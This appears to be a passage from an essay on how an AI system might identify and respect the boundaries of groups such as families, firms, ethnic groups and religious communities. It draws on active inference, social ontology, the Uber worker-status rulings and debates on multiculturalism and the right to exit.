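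This is evidence that fairly simple social abilities can improve a group's performance, but it is of little help in finding where a group ends. Kaufmann and colleagues treat the collective as isolated and give it no sensory or active states, so it has no blanket. They also chose what the system expects. They admit that, in real life, the statistical boundaries of people are "often transient, distributed, and multiple", unlike those of cells in a body.

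Waade and colleagues asked whether an outsider could describe a group as a single agent. Their simulated group repeatedly chooses among three options, one of which gives the preferred outcome 80% of the time and the others 20%. One member observes each outcome and passes it on. Then 4, 8, 16 or 100 internal members vote, and another member acts, choosing each option with a probability equal to its share of the vote. The researchers fitted a model of one decision-maker to the group's observations and actions, as a psychologist might do for a volunteer. They estimated how consistently this decision-maker chose the option it believed was best.

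When the internal members were all equally consistent, the group was exactly as consistent as they were. When they varied, the group's consistency was close to their average. The group looked far more decisive than its members when the acting member always took the option with the most votes, and the effect grew with the size of the group. A simple calculation may explain this. Suppose each of a hundred members independently votes for the best option half the time and for each of the other two a quarter of the time. If the acting member chooses options in proportion to their votes, it picks the best one half the time, but if it always takes the option with the most votes, it picks the best one more than 99% of the time.

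So the same kind of model can describe a person and a group, and the group's character depends on how it counts votes as well as on who its members are. In a final experiment, the members wanted different things, and the group's estimated consistency fell sharply because their votes contradicted each other. Waade and colleagues point out that an agent with no preferences would produce similar behaviour. This is a problem for using AI to infer a group's consent from its behaviour, because a town bitterly divided over a new dam might look just like one that doesn't care.

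Waade and colleagues positioned the members by hand, without a separation of timescales, so they did not test whether a group forms its own boundary. *What the flock knows that the birds do not* (2025) comes closer to testing this. In its simulation, each agent minimises its own free energy while responding to its neighbours. As the agents organise themselves, a higher-level blanket forms around the flock, with its own sensory, active and internal states. However, a flock is a favourable case because its members all do much the same thing. Ramstead and colleagues, who simulated groups of neurons that jointly encode a stimulus, likewise apply their account to living systems that share a model of the world. That might nearly describe a congregation, but not a country with two governments.

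### Carrying the past into the future

Krakauer and colleagues define an individual as any collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future, a definition that does not start with agents. They wanted visitors to another planet to be able to apply it without knowing in advance what life there looked like, so they avoided features such as membranes and reproduction.

Let S be the group's present state, S′ its next state and E the present state of everything around it. Krakauer and colleagues define three measures:

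Organismal individuality: A* = I(S′; S)

Colonial individuality: A = I(S′; S | E)

Environmental determination: nC = I(S′; E | S)

A* and nC are the same as autonomy and leakage in the example of the firm and its contractor. The new measure, A, is how much the group's present state helps an observer who already knows the surroundings to predict the group's next state. Four imaginary groups show how the measures can differ. Each group has two possible states, and the weather and prices are as random as a coin toss.

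| Group | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A religious order that alternates two rites whatever the weather | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Farmers who sow and harvest in step with the seasons | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Herders who switch between two camps whenever the rains fail | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Traders who copy the last movement in prices | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the order's own past predicts its future. The farmers' past predicts their future equally well, but so does the calendar, because they have absorbed a regularity of their surroundings. Krakauer and colleagues expect well-adapted organisms to combine both kinds of information. Someone who knows both the herders' current camp and the state of the rains can predict their next camp exactly, but someone who knows only one of these can't. This is the colonial pattern, in which a group persists through constant interaction with its surroundings, as many microbes do.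 The traders merely follow the market. Krakauer and colleagues compare such cases to a vortex that exists because of a difference in temperature.

The measures are well defined, but which of them identifies a community is less settled. In the 2014 version, Krakauer and colleagues expected a colony or community to have a high value of A* − A. For the herders this difference is −1, the lowest in the table, so a researcher using it to look for communities could easily have discarded them. By 2020 Krakauer and colleagues were using A to identify colonies, which would pick out the herders.

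The theory also suits societies because it treats individuality as a matter of degree and allows individuals to contain other individuals. Krakauer and colleagues note that in many ant species, most workers never reproduce and neither does the colony, yet the colony preserves its past and adapts. A colony may also live in several separate places. By the same reasoning, a parish, its diocese and the whole church could each be an individual to some degree, and nobody would have to decide which of them was the real unit. A language with two hundred elderly speakers might have a low score, but it would not be excluded altogether, as it might be under a test of self-repair. Krakauer and colleagues expect their method to reveal new individuals at the level of societies, including some that scientists now dismiss as by-products of lower-level processes.

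An AI would still need to know how a group's score should affect the way it treats the group. A prison may preserve its routines more faithfully than a family does, but few people would conclude that the prison's boundary deserves more respect.

Finding the groups is also hard. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment. One variable for each of the 25 people connected with Rosa's bakery gives more than 33 million candidate groups, and for a village of 300 people the number has 91 digits. Krakauer and colleagues left an efficient search for future work. The result also depends on which variables are chosen. Rajpal and colleagues stress that the "environment" in their ecosystem study contains only the other species, not the soil or the climate. Someone who recorded only the bakery's staff would likewise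 find a boundary among the staff, whatever the family or the customers were doing.

### When the parts and the whole are both agents

Some alignment researchers want a theory of this kind for their own reasons. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit (2024) sees the main problem as alignment's lack of good mathematics for agents that consist of other agents, such as states and their citizens. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, from Kulveit's group, contrasts this with game theory, which covers "horizontal" relations between agents at the same level. Game theory can model bargaining between two firms, but there is no equally good account of the "vertical" relation between a firm and its employees.

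Kulveit wants a formalism that meets three requirements. The part and the whole must be the same type of mathematical object, which rules out a model in which agents vote and the result is a contract. These objects must have something like goals and beliefs. The formalism must also describe real conflicts between levels, including cases where the whole gains agency at the expense of its parts. Active inference appeals to Kulveit because it tries to express everything as beliefs, at every level.

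The simulations partly do this. Waade and colleagues use the same model, with beliefs and preferences, for the members and for the group. But when members disagree, their conflict appears at the group level only as noise. The score that Kaufmann and colleagues use has a worse defect from Kulveit's point of view, because it improves when members give up their private goals and doesn't measure what they lose. Kulveit hopes for a theory of what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. Without something similar, an AI that protected the boundaries of states might protect a government's control over its citizens as part of the state's integrity.

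Kulveit would also apply the theory to an AI whose parts pursue different objectives, and to conflicting wishes within the person it serves. One commenter doubted that mathematics would help so much, because economists and political scientists use formal models for pieces of a system and combine many tools to understand the whole. Kulveit answered that a formal specification of how values may change is more likely to hold up as AI systems become more intelligent. This is plausible and gives a reason to want such a theory, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

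Kulveit writes "I don't have a satisfactory answer yet" about what distinguishes a real composite agent from agents who merely happen to be together. The working test, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is whether attributing beliefs and goals to the collective helps to predict it. An ant colony probably passes this test, and a crowd in a shopping centre does not. A composite agent can be weak, and Kulveit's example is a university's Tea Appreciation Society.

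### The list of members

Dennett's test, like the nesting construction, applies to a collective that someone has already picked out. De Vries begins with N agents, and the division into inward-facing and outward-facing states depends entirely on which agents are chosen. Suppose Rosa and her daughter discuss the price of rye bread. The construction works equally well whether or not Rosa is among the N agents. If both are, their conversation takes place inside the group. If only her daughter is, Rosa's words are an outside influence, and her daughter's hearing of them is part of the group's blanket.

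The three conditions allow even an absurd list of people to be described as one collective agent. For example, a baker in Lyon and a fisher in Osaka who never meet and have no effect on each other can satisfy all three. No influence passes between them, so none bypasses their blankets. For the same reason, each of them thinks faster than the other can affect them. And if each is in a steady state independently of the other, so is the pair.

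A defender could also require that a group adapt as a group. *The Markov blankets of life*, which set out the idea of nested blankets in 2018, distinguishes "mere" active inference from an "adaptive" kind and argues that only the adaptive kind makes a system autonomous. The baker and the fisher presumably wouldn't meet this requirement. But an AI couldn't use it to decide whether Rosa belongs to the bakery, since the twenty-four others might also adapt as a group, with Rosa as an unusually influential part of their surroundings.

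## The view that rules and recognition make the boundary

On the rule-based view, people themselves determine, by custom or law, who belongs to a group, and the group has a boundary because they treat it as having one.

### A wall that turns into a line of stones

The philosopher John Searle imagines a tribe that builds a wall around its territory. The wall physically keeps people out at first, but it slowly decays until only a line of stones remains. Anyone could step over the stones, so they keep people out only because the tribe and its neighbours still accept them as the border.

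Searle's formula for such cases is

X counts as Y in context C

The stones (X) count as the border (Y) among the tribe and its neighbours (C), just as a piece of green paper counts as a dollar bill in the United States. In *What Is an Institution?*, Searle (2007) defines an institution as any collectively accepted system of rules that enables people to create facts of this kind. The status lets the object do things its physical structure alone would not. Smit and Buekens (2023) count countries, borders and presidents among the standard examples.

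A supporter of the causal view can accept the stones, since people stop at them and an observer could measure that. The bakery is a harder case. Suppose Rosa's absent son sells his 20% to an equally distant stranger. The company replaces his name in its register with the buyer's, and nothing else at the bakery changes. The son had no influence on the bakery before the sale and has none after it, but he is no longer a member of the company and the stranger now is.

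The sale does change what would happen if the shareholders voted. But only an observer who knew the company's rules would know to watch for a vote, and there may not be one for years.

Two critics of Searle, Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala, think that "counts as" rules reduce to ordinary instructions of the form "do X". If they are right, a border is a set of instructions such as "graze your sheep on this side", and an AI might learn where it runs by watching what people do. In *Status functions and institutional facts*, Searle replies that the reduction fails for property and that his rivals do not address the rights and duties that come with a status. Hindriks and Guala could answer that a shareholder's right to vote is just the instruction "count his vote if he casts one". That may be so, but a shareholder who has never voted is then inside the company because of the instruction, and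 an AI could not learn this from anything he has done.

The philosopher Barry Smith raises a more awkward objection in his exchange with Searle, *The Construction of Social Reality* (Smith and Searle 2003), where the two disagree about whether there is always an X to count as something. Smith points out that the border of Colorado is a mathematical line, with no molecules to count as anything. Money in a bank account has no X either, because the blip on the bank's computer only records the money, as an IOU records a debt.

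A company seems to be in the same position. Its owners could sell its equipment, replace the staff and lose the certificate of incorporation, and the company would still exist. Searle later accepted that the law can create a company without any object becoming the company. His main idea still holds, since directors and shareholders have their powers only because other people accept the rules that confer them. But an AI looking for a company's boundary will find mostly records, which can be wrong.

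### What makes a member, and what makes the rule

The philosopher Brian Epstein distinguishes the facts that make a particular person a member, which he calls grounds, from the facts that established the test for membership, which he calls anchors. *Epstein on Anchors and Grounds* applies the distinction to Searle's dollar bill. The bill is money because the Bureau of Engraving and Printing issued it, which is the ground. The anchor is people's collective acceptance of the rule that bills from the Bureau are money.

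The same distinction works for a company and a country:

| | Ground | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a company | The company has entered her in its register of shareholders, with her agreement | Company legislation, court rulings, the practice of registrars |
| Citizen of a country | Her parents were citizens when she was born | The constitution, nationality law, treaties, the practice of officials |

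If the bakery is a British company, its "members" in the legal sense are its shareholders, so Rosa and the son-in-law are out.

A person can lose membership through a change in the facts that ground it or in the rule that makes those facts count. A citizen who renounces her nationality changes the facts. But if a parliament decides that having citizen parents is no longer enough, thousands of people could become foreigners overnight, although nobody has moved and nothing else about them has changed. An AI that guarded the country by measuring what got in and out would detect no change. This is probably the best argument for the rule-based view, because most people would think that something very serious had happened to those citizens' membership, and only the change in the rule explains what happened.

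Searle's anchor is collective acceptance, which is an odd way to describe nationality law, since few citizens have read it. Epstein allows many more kinds of anchor. *Anchoring versus Grounding* (Epstein 2019) lists some of the factors that fix who is a war criminal, including customary practice, old cases, statutes, jury decisions and treaties. *Collective Attitudes and the Anthropocentric View* quotes Epstein's hope for a theory without "one secret sauce" behind the whole social world.

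Some philosophers doubt that anchors are a separate category. According to Epstein, in *Replies to Hawley, Mikkola and Hindriks*, both Hawley and Mikkola argue that grounding is enough without anchoring, so that the nationality act would be one more fact that makes someone a citizen. An AI would need the distinction in practice whoever is right, because forging a birth certificate is fraud and campaigning to amend the nationality act is usually politics, even though both may get the same person a passport.

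### Boundaries that people cross

Ethnic groups are a better test of the view than companies, because most ethnic groups have no register. Barth (1969), in *Ethnic Groups and Boundaries*, drew on fieldwork by several anthropologists to argue that ethnic boundaries persisted while people moved across them, and while the groups on either side depended on each other for trade or protection. He was arguing against an assumption once common among anthropologists, that peoples stayed distinct because they lived apart.

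One example is the Yao, a hill people on the southern edge of the Chinese area. In each generation, outsiders equal to about 10% of the Yao joined them. Most were children, whom a household head bought, adopted and brought fully into the household's rituals. If a tenth of every generation came from outside and mixed evenly with the rest, the group would still be the Yao after seven generations, even though less than half of its ancestry (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48) would go back to the original Yao.

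The culture inside a boundary can also change. Pathans in the southern mountains told Barth that the Pathans of Swat, farther north, were "no longer Pathan" because they behaved so badly. Judged by customs alone, the southerners had a point, because social organisation in Swat looked more like that of the neighbouring Panjabis. But after Barth explained the conditions in the north, the southerners agreed that the Swat Pathans still counted as Pathans, and grudgingly admitted that they themselves might act the same way there.

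Barth concluded that the critical feature of an ethnic group is that people assign themselves to it and others assign them to it. People may treat a style of dress as decisive and ignore a much larger difference. He thought nobody could predict from first principles which features they would pick. An AI with a complete list of customs could therefore put Swat on the wrong side of the boundary.

Part of Barth's account fits the causal view fairly well. He argued that stable relations between ethnic groups require rules that permit contact in some areas of life, such as the market, and prevent it in others, such as religion or the home. These rules resemble a membrane with channels, and an AI might detect that two populations trade but do not worship together. However, people decide which group a stranger belongs to before they apply the rules to him. When a family changes its identity, the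 kinds of contact it is allowed change too.

Recognition depends on shared standards, though. A southern Pathan man wins respect by speaking in the tribal council. If he loses his position and becomes the client of a Baluch leader, he cannot speak in any council. He is then a failure by Pathan standards but may be doing quite well by Baluch standards. Barth used this difference to explain why Pathans became Baluch.

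In Darfur, some farmers of the Fur people became nomadic Baggara Arabs once they had saved enough wealth, because they could invest it in cattle but not in village farming. Barth expected new fruit orchards to slow this movement or even reverse it for a while. So an AI's agricultural advice could change who was Fur without altering any membership rule or entering anyone's home.

In *Ethnicity without Groups* (2004), the sociologist Rogers Brubaker warns against a further mistake, which he calls groupism. He argues that scholars and politicians too easily treat an ethnic category as a group with clear limits, shared interests and the ability to act. A category is a label for sorting people, who may act together during a crisis and have little to do with each other a year later. Pachucki, Pendergrass and Lamont (2007), in *Boundary processes*, credit Brubaker and his colleagues with showing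 how such identities work in people's thinking. The best-known case studied by Brubaker's team is the Transylvanian city of Cluj, where nationalist politicians fought bitterly in the 1990s over Romanian and Hungarian symbols while most residents gave ethnicity little attention in daily life.

As Brubaker's warning implies, agreeing on who belongs to a category does not create a body that could accept or refuse anything. Everyone in Cluj may agree on who is Hungarian, but an AI that wanted the consent of "the Hungarians of Cluj" would find parties, churches and schools, each with its own members and officers. If it treated one of them as speaking for all Hungarians there, it would be helping to turn the category into a group and giving that organisation a good deal of power.

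### Where a firm ends

Firms have more paperwork than ethnic groups, but they still don't have a single boundary. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy every task on the market. He answered that using the market has costs, because a buyer has to find suppliers, discover prices and negotiate contracts. Organising work inside a firm also has costs, which tend to rise as the firm grows. A firm should therefore expand until organising one more task inside costs as much as buying it outside.

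Suppose the bakery has several delivery routes. Hiring a haulier costs £50 per route, including the time spent haggling. Running the nth route with the bakery's own vans costs 25 + 5n pounds, because each extra route makes the schedule harder to manage. The first route costs £30 and the fifth costs £50, so the bakery's boundary falls at the fifth. If an app then cuts the price of outside delivery to £40, the boundary moves back to the third route, even though no law has changed and nobody has changed their mind about what the bakery is.

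Coase's account of a firm's edge explains how much the firm will do for itself. The edge does not measure leakage, and recognition does not create it. The account applies to tasks, so it does not settle whether a particular van driver belongs to the bakery on a particular morning. Coase turned to law for that question, comparing his account with the legal relation of "master and servant", which was distinguished by the master's right to control the work.

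Company law sets a company's boundary by property and debts. The bakery company owns the ovens, its shareholders own shares, and a creditor of the company cannot normally take a shareholder's house. When one company controls others, accountants usually draw a wider boundary and combine them all in one set of group accounts, although each remains a separate legal person with its own debts. Employment law draws a third boundary around the people to whom the firm owes certain protections, which may include a van driver who is outside the company law boundary and irrelevant to the accounting one.

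### One driver on both sides of the edge

Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar drove private-hire cars in London and got their passengers through Uber's app. They claimed the minimum wage and paid holiday, which British employment law grants to "workers". Uber argued that they were in business for themselves and that it was only their booking agent. In *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021), six UK Supreme Court judges unanimously sided with the drivers.

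Much about the drivers' work put them outside Uber. They bought, insured and fuelled their own cars. They chose their own hours and could drive for a direct competitor. They had no uniform, and Uber discouraged those in London from displaying its brand.

But once a driver logged on, Uber controlled a great deal. It set the maximum fare and wrote the terms of the contract. Drivers who accepted fewer than 80% of requests received warnings. If their acceptance rate stayed low, the app could log them off for ten minutes after they declined three trips in a row. Uber also removed experienced drivers whose average rating stayed below 4.4 out of 5. It restricted contact with passengers to stop drivers from building up their own customers. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of the case, drivers could in practice earn more only by working longer.

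Uber's corporate structure weakened its argument. The drivers had signed agreements with Uber BV, a Dutch company, but the licence to accept bookings in London belonged to its subsidiary, Uber London. Uber London had no written contract with the drivers, and the judges found no evidence that the drivers had ever authorised it to act as their agent. Group accounts would show the two companies as one business, but they were separate for the question of agency.

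The judges also held that written agreements were the wrong place to start. The legislation is meant to protect people who depend on an organisation that controls their work, and such organisations usually write the contracts. Uber did not recognise Aslam as a worker, but he was one under the statute as the judges read it. The rule-based view therefore doesn't imply that a group's most powerful member can set its boundary by describing it.

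An advocate of the causal view might claim this case, since the judges decided it by looking at who controlled whom. To some extent they did measure influence. But the ruling upheld a tribunal's finding that the drivers were workers without being employees. The UK government's *Employment status and employment rights*, its guidance for lawyers and personnel managers, explains that courts weigh many of the same factors for both categories and set a higher threshold for employees. So the same amount of control puts a driver inside for some purposes and outside for others:

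| Purpose | Position of a driver like Aslam |
|---|---|
| Minimum wage, paid holiday, protection for whistleblowers | Inside |
| Unfair dismissal, redundancy pay, maternity leave | Outside |
| Paying for the car and its fuel | Outside |
| Voting as a shareholder | Outside, unless he buys shares |
| Counting his working hours | Inside while he is logged on, within his licensed area and willing to take trips |

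Someone who measured Uber's control over Aslam perfectly would still need the thresholds to fill in the first two rows. Parliament and the courts set those thresholds, and nothing in the car or the app determines them. This is where the causal view most clearly has to be supplemented with rules, though applying rules often requires causal facts.

Tax rules draw further boundaries. According to the government's guidance, the tax system has only two categories, employed and self-employed, and a person's status for employment rights does not necessarily carry over. According to *VAT guidance FAQs* from LITRG, a British tax charity, the authorities generally treat drivers in London as supplying their services to the platform for value added tax (VAT), and drivers elsewhere as supplying them directly to passengers.

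A firm can try to move such a boundary through the courts, as Uber later did. After losing its claim to be a mere agent in London, Uber sought a ruling that operators in the rest of England and Wales must also contract directly with passengers. Two rivals opposed it, and the UK Supreme Court ruled in their favour in *D.E.L.T.A. Merseyside Limited and another v Uber Britannia Limited* (2025). Tax Adviser's *Private hire operators* (2025) explains that operators outside London may still work as agents, so they do not automatically owe VAT on the whole fare.

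In January 2026, the UK government's *Black cabs backed with fairer tax system* announced that large operators could no longer use a scheme for travel companies that typically cut their effective VAT rate to 4%. Outside London, Uber has since become an agent that sells only the booking. City AM's *Uber drivers plot exodus as platform swerves ‘taxi tax’* reports that VAT there now falls only on Uber's fee, and that most drivers earn too little to have to charge it. On a £12 fare with a 20% fee, both including VAT at 20%, the VAT would be £2 if Uber sold the ride and 40p if it sold only the booking.

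Uber's British general manager told TaxiPoint, in *Agent model brings Uber operations in line with rest of UK private hire sector* (2026), that drivers would keep their worker status and holiday pay. Uber therefore acts as agent for a driver in Manchester when a passenger books a ride, even though he is still Uber's worker and entitled to holiday pay.

### Copying the boundaries that the law protects

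If rules make the boundary, an AI could look up the rules. The commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* proposed roughly this for cases where several boundaries are possible. Designers could match the boundaries that the law currently protects, instead of deriving every boundary objectively or enforcing only the few they could derive. The commenter expected this to make davidad's "open agency architecture", the safety plan he was then working on, easier to deploy because it would fit existing policies. The commenter guessed that the boundaries that emerge without any such choice might be enough for preserving life.

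The proposal works well for much of the bakery case, because the AI can work out who decides without a theory of what the bakery really is. The daughter agrees to let the AI valuing the company read its accounts, and her brothers object. Under British company law, the directors normally decide such things, and a simple majority of votes can appoint or remove directors. The daughter has 60% of the votes, so she will usually get her way, but she cannot rewrite the company's constitution alone, because that takes three-quarters of the votes.

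The law also sorts most of the threats to the bakery into lawful and unlawful ones. Copying the recipe file without permission is unlawful. Opening a cheaper shop across the road is lawful, and so is hiring the son-in-law, unless he has signed a valid agreement not to work for competitors. Judges and legislators have spent a long time distinguishing harmful competition from ordinary competition, and an AI that started again from measurements of influence would probably do worse.

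But the Uber case exposes a difficulty, because the law protects several boundaries around the same firm. Suppose someone tells an AI to keep Uber's confidential plans inside the company, and a driver asks to see them. To decide whether to show him, the AI would need a rule about confidential information, not his right to holiday pay or his VAT position. To choose that rule, it would first need to know that the relevant purpose was confidentiality. An AI can therefore use the instruction "match the legal boundary" only if someone has specified what the boundary is for.

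Another question is who makes the law. Dobusch, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a critical study of boundaries in and around organizations*, argue that the ability to redraw or resist boundaries is unequally distributed, so some people mostly live with boundaries that others have drawn around them. After a Californian ruling threatened its business, Uber backed Proposition 22, a ballot measure on the status of drivers. Engadget's *UK Supreme Court rules that Uber should treat drivers as workers* (2021) puts the cost of advertising for it at $220 million and reports that the measure undid both the ruling and an earlier law that gave drivers more protection. Voters approved the measure, so it is arguable whether this was capture or democracy. Either way, an AI that matched the law would have moved drivers across the boundary the day the measure took effect.

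The British case is some evidence on the other side, because two drivers defeated a multinational in court. Courts occasionally give weaker parties a chance to move a boundary in their favour, and weaker parties might not have that chance if an AI company chose the boundary itself.

Openly unjust law is a worse problem. Smith describes how officials in East Germany between 1945 and 1949 blacked out the old owners' titles in land registers or tore out the pages, and how the administration that had taken the land wrote in new owners. An AI that followed legally protected boundaries in 1950 would have defended the new owners against the people whose land it had been. Smith uses the case to show that counting as the owner differs from being the owner.

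This is a problem for the rule-based view as well as for the AI proposal. If recognition makes the boundary, and everyone with power recognises the new owner, it is hard to explain why the old owner still has a claim. Defenders can appeal to a different rule, such as the law before the seizure or an international standard. But then the AI has to decide which rule takes priority, and it can't do that by consulting the current register. The same difficulty arises when two states claim the same valley, or when people disagree about who belongs to a tribe, a church or a nation.

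Most families and cultures present the opposite problem, because there is too little law to match. Officials record births and marriages, but no register shows that a household has treated a neighbour as an aunt for thirty years. Barth reports in his later essay *Boundaries and connections* that some peoples do not think of their groups as having boundaries. The Basseri, nomads in Iran, moved camp about every third day, and a camp lasted only as long as each household decided to move with the others. Each group had the right to use certain pastures at certain times. An AI that searched a land register for Basseri territory would find nothing to protect. If it then let a farmer fence off an apparently unused valley in February, the herds might arrive in March with nowhere to go.

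Enforcing an official boundary can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Dobusch and colleagues describe research on Māori care workers in New Zealand, whose employers set "professional" limits on their relations with clients to stop clients' emotional needs from overwhelming them. The workers understood care as a relationship of trust and give-and-take, and found that the limits got in the way of it. An AI that enforced the employers' recognised boundary would override another, unwritten one.

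The commenter mentioned customs alongside local laws, and customary practice is on Epstein's list of anchors. So a more generous version of the proposal would tell the AI to match unwritten rules too. That would cover the Basseri and the Māori carers, but the AI could no longer look the answer up, which was the proposal's main attraction. It would have to ask people, as an anthropologist does. When Barth asked the southern Pathans who was a Pathan, their answer changed after he explained the conditions in Swat. An AI that put such questions to millions of people would also change some of their answers.

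## The view that individuals come first

Normative individualists hold that groups matter morally only through what happens to individuals. On this view, the AI could protect each person's body, home, property and freedom to associate with others, and this would protect whatever is worth protecting in a bakery or a nomads' camp. A normative individualist would therefore tell the AI not to ask people who belongs to which group.

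This view seems to make most of the five questions unnecessary. No collective counts for its own sake, so nobody has to decide who is in it or what belongs to it. Every boundary an AI might cross belongs to some person, who may accept or refuse the crossing. To get the recipe for the rye loaf, the supermarket chain's AI should ask Rosa, because the recipe is in her head.

### Freedom to associate

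The political theorist Chandran Kukathas defends an austere version of this view in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?* (2001). He describes society as a mass of overlapping communities that grow and shrink with circumstances and with their members' loyalty. People are free to join them, and a group lasts only as long as enough people choose to keep it going. It has no right to survive, so it can't demand a subsidy for a dying language or an exemption from the criminal law. But the state has no right to make it more liberal. A group's leaders have whatever authority its members accept, and any member may leave.

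His main reason is distrust of power. He accepts that elites usually dominate their communities, but he doubts that a stronger authority would fix this, because elites are also better placed than weaker members to capture it. He gives the example of Australian governments that took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families and raised them in white foster homes, mostly with good intentions. The argument applies at least as strongly to a powerful AI, which could interfere in far more families than any government department.

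People who associate freely want to choose their company. Suppose a choir expels a singer, but he keeps coming to rehearsals. Respect for the other singers' freedom seems to require keeping him out. If half of them want him back, though, an AI has to know who may decide for the choir. On Kukathas's view, an AI doesn't have to judge which groups deserve to survive, but it still has to know how each group makes its decisions.

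### Agents without claims of their own

An individualist can accept that groups are real. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in their book *Group Agency* that some groups are agents in their own right, but that a group should have rights and powers only to the extent that these serve individuals.

Their case for group agency draws on a puzzle about voting. Suppose Rosa's three children have one vote each and agree that they should sell the bakery only if the price is fair and the buyer will keep the staff.

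| | Is the price fair? | Will the buyer keep the staff? | Should we sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elder son | Yes | No | No |
| Younger son | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three family members has consistent views, but the views held by a majority are inconsistent with one another, so the family must overrule a majority on at least one question to act coherently. If it follows the majority on the two reasons, it will sell even though two of the three members oppose selling, and the family's view will not simply be the one most of its members hold.

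An AI could therefore treat the bakery as an agent when predicting what it will do, and still owe it nothing for its own sake. But the AI couldn't ignore the bakery's boundaries. If people are better off when companies can own ovens and keep secrets, the bakery has a derived claim to its ovens and secrets, and to honour that claim an AI must know which ovens belong to the bakery.

The same is true of cultural rights. The political theorist Jacob Levy notes that someone who thinks only individual rights matter morally may still support many cultural claims, if they are restated in terms of individual rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* distinguishes rights that members hold individually from rights that a group holds as a group. A Sikh man's exemption from a motorcycle helmet law is an individual right, but applying it requires knowing who is a Sikh. Individualism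 explains why boundaries matter, but it does not imply that an AI can do without them.

### Behind a protected edge

Individualists have a stronger case when they point to the people whom groups have harmed. Okin (1998) argues in *Feminism and Multiculturalism* that defenders of group rights overlook power differences within groups, especially at home, where families pass on much of their culture and outsiders rarely look.

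One of Okin's cases began in December 1996, when a recent immigrant from rural Iraq asked the police in a midwestern American town to find his missing daughter. He said he had married his two daughters, aged thirteen and fourteen, to friends of his in their late twenties, and that one girl had run away with her boyfriend. The police found her and arrested the father, both husbands and the boyfriend. Okin thinks no outsider would have learned of the marriages if the father had not gone to the police. An AI that respected the family as a single bounded unit, with the father as its spokesman, would have had good reason to help him get his daughter back.

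The best-known legal case about children inside a protected group comes from New Glarus, Wisconsin, where the law required children to attend school until sixteen. Three fathers from Amish churches, which keep apart from the modern world, took their children out of school after the eighth grade, at fourteen or fifteen. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)* recounts that a court fined each father $5, but the US Supreme Court sided with the fathers six to one.

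The Supreme Court's opinion emphasized the danger that two more years of school would pose to the Amish community. *The Right to Exit Religion* (Rothschild, 2025) interprets the opinion as treating such communities as valuable in themselves, beyond what they do for their members. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, objected that only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified about her own beliefs. He wrote that an Amish child might want to be "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer".

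Rothschild argues that lawyers have missed a limit in the ruling. The justices accepted that Wisconsin had a compelling interest in making sure Amish children could leave, but they thought eight years of school were enough for that. Justice Byron White, writing for himself and two others, said it would have been a very different case if the parents had refused all schooling. Counting Douglas, four of the seven justices made their votes depend on the children's freedom to leave. Rothschild's reading is persuasive about those four but, as Rothschild admits, fits Chief Justice Warren Burger less well, because Burger also warned that two more years of compulsory school would go far towards deciding a child's religious future. When the Supreme Court relied on *Yoder* again in 2025, in a case about books with gay and transgender themes in public schools, it stressed the parents' liberty and, Rothschild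 complains, neglected the children's.

Suppose a fifteen-year-old Amish girl asks an AI to teach her physics. Teaching her would respect her boundary but cross her community's, and refusing would do the reverse. Individualism at least ensures that the AI considers what she wants. But it doesn't settle whether the AI should teach her, because her parents are individuals too, and many parents regard raising their children in their faith as one of the freedoms most worth protecting.

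### Whether a right to leave is enough

Kukathas relies heavily on the right to leave. In an earlier article, *Are there any Cultural Rights?* (1992), he said that the state should annul a forced marriage if someone appeals to it, but that immigrant communities were otherwise entitled to try to live by their own ways. Okin replied that this permits parents to coerce a daughter if they can get away with it. A family has many ways to stop her from appealing. And if she has learned from birth to think of herself as inferior, her going along with the marriage is weak evidence that it is legitimate.

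In his 2001 article, Kukathas concedes nearly all of this, but answers that treating women's stated preferences as inauthentic also deprives them of a voice. He thinks outsiders should be slow to override a practice that members don't reject, though they may criticise it freely. In *Susan Okin Responds*, Okin suggests talking separately to a culture's women, particularly the young ones, whenever its spokesmen claim group rights. An AI could hold such conversations far more cheaply than a government could. But some families would see a private interview with their daughter as the kind of intrusion that a boundary should prevent.

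The Amish give their young people a chance to leave, but the choice may not be free. Mazie's *Consenting Adults?* (2005) describes rumspringa, a period of a year or more, starting at sixteen, when the church releases young people from its rules. They can try cars, alcohol and rock music before deciding whether to be baptised. Rothschild quotes the sociologist Donald Kraybill, who thinks that their upbringing steers them towards the church and that this is probably why more than 90% join. The figure alone can't show this, since people also stay in places they like. Mazie concludes that exit is a deeply flawed test. A meaningful chance to leave requires more than people who would leave such groups alone assume, and providing one would take more intervention than reformers expect.

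Rothschild's own evidence comes from Hasidic Jews in New York, where the obstacles to leaving are easier to see. The state has long tolerated schools that give children, especially boys, too little secular education to manage easily outside the community. When one parent has left, courts have awarded custody to the parent who stayed. They have also ordered that children remain in Hasidic schools and that the parent who left follow the schools' religious rules at home. An unhappy father may therefore stay even though he is legally free to leave, because he could lose his children.

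People can also agree in advance to give up their right to leave. In 2022 a California appeals court refused to hold former Scientologists to an "irrevocable" promise to take all disputes with the church to its own tribunals. An AI that treated every recorded consent as permanent would have held them to that promise. An AI also shouldn't infer consent from the fact that nobody leaves a community, since people may stay because life there is very good or because leaving is very hard.

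### Keeping outsiders out without keeping members in

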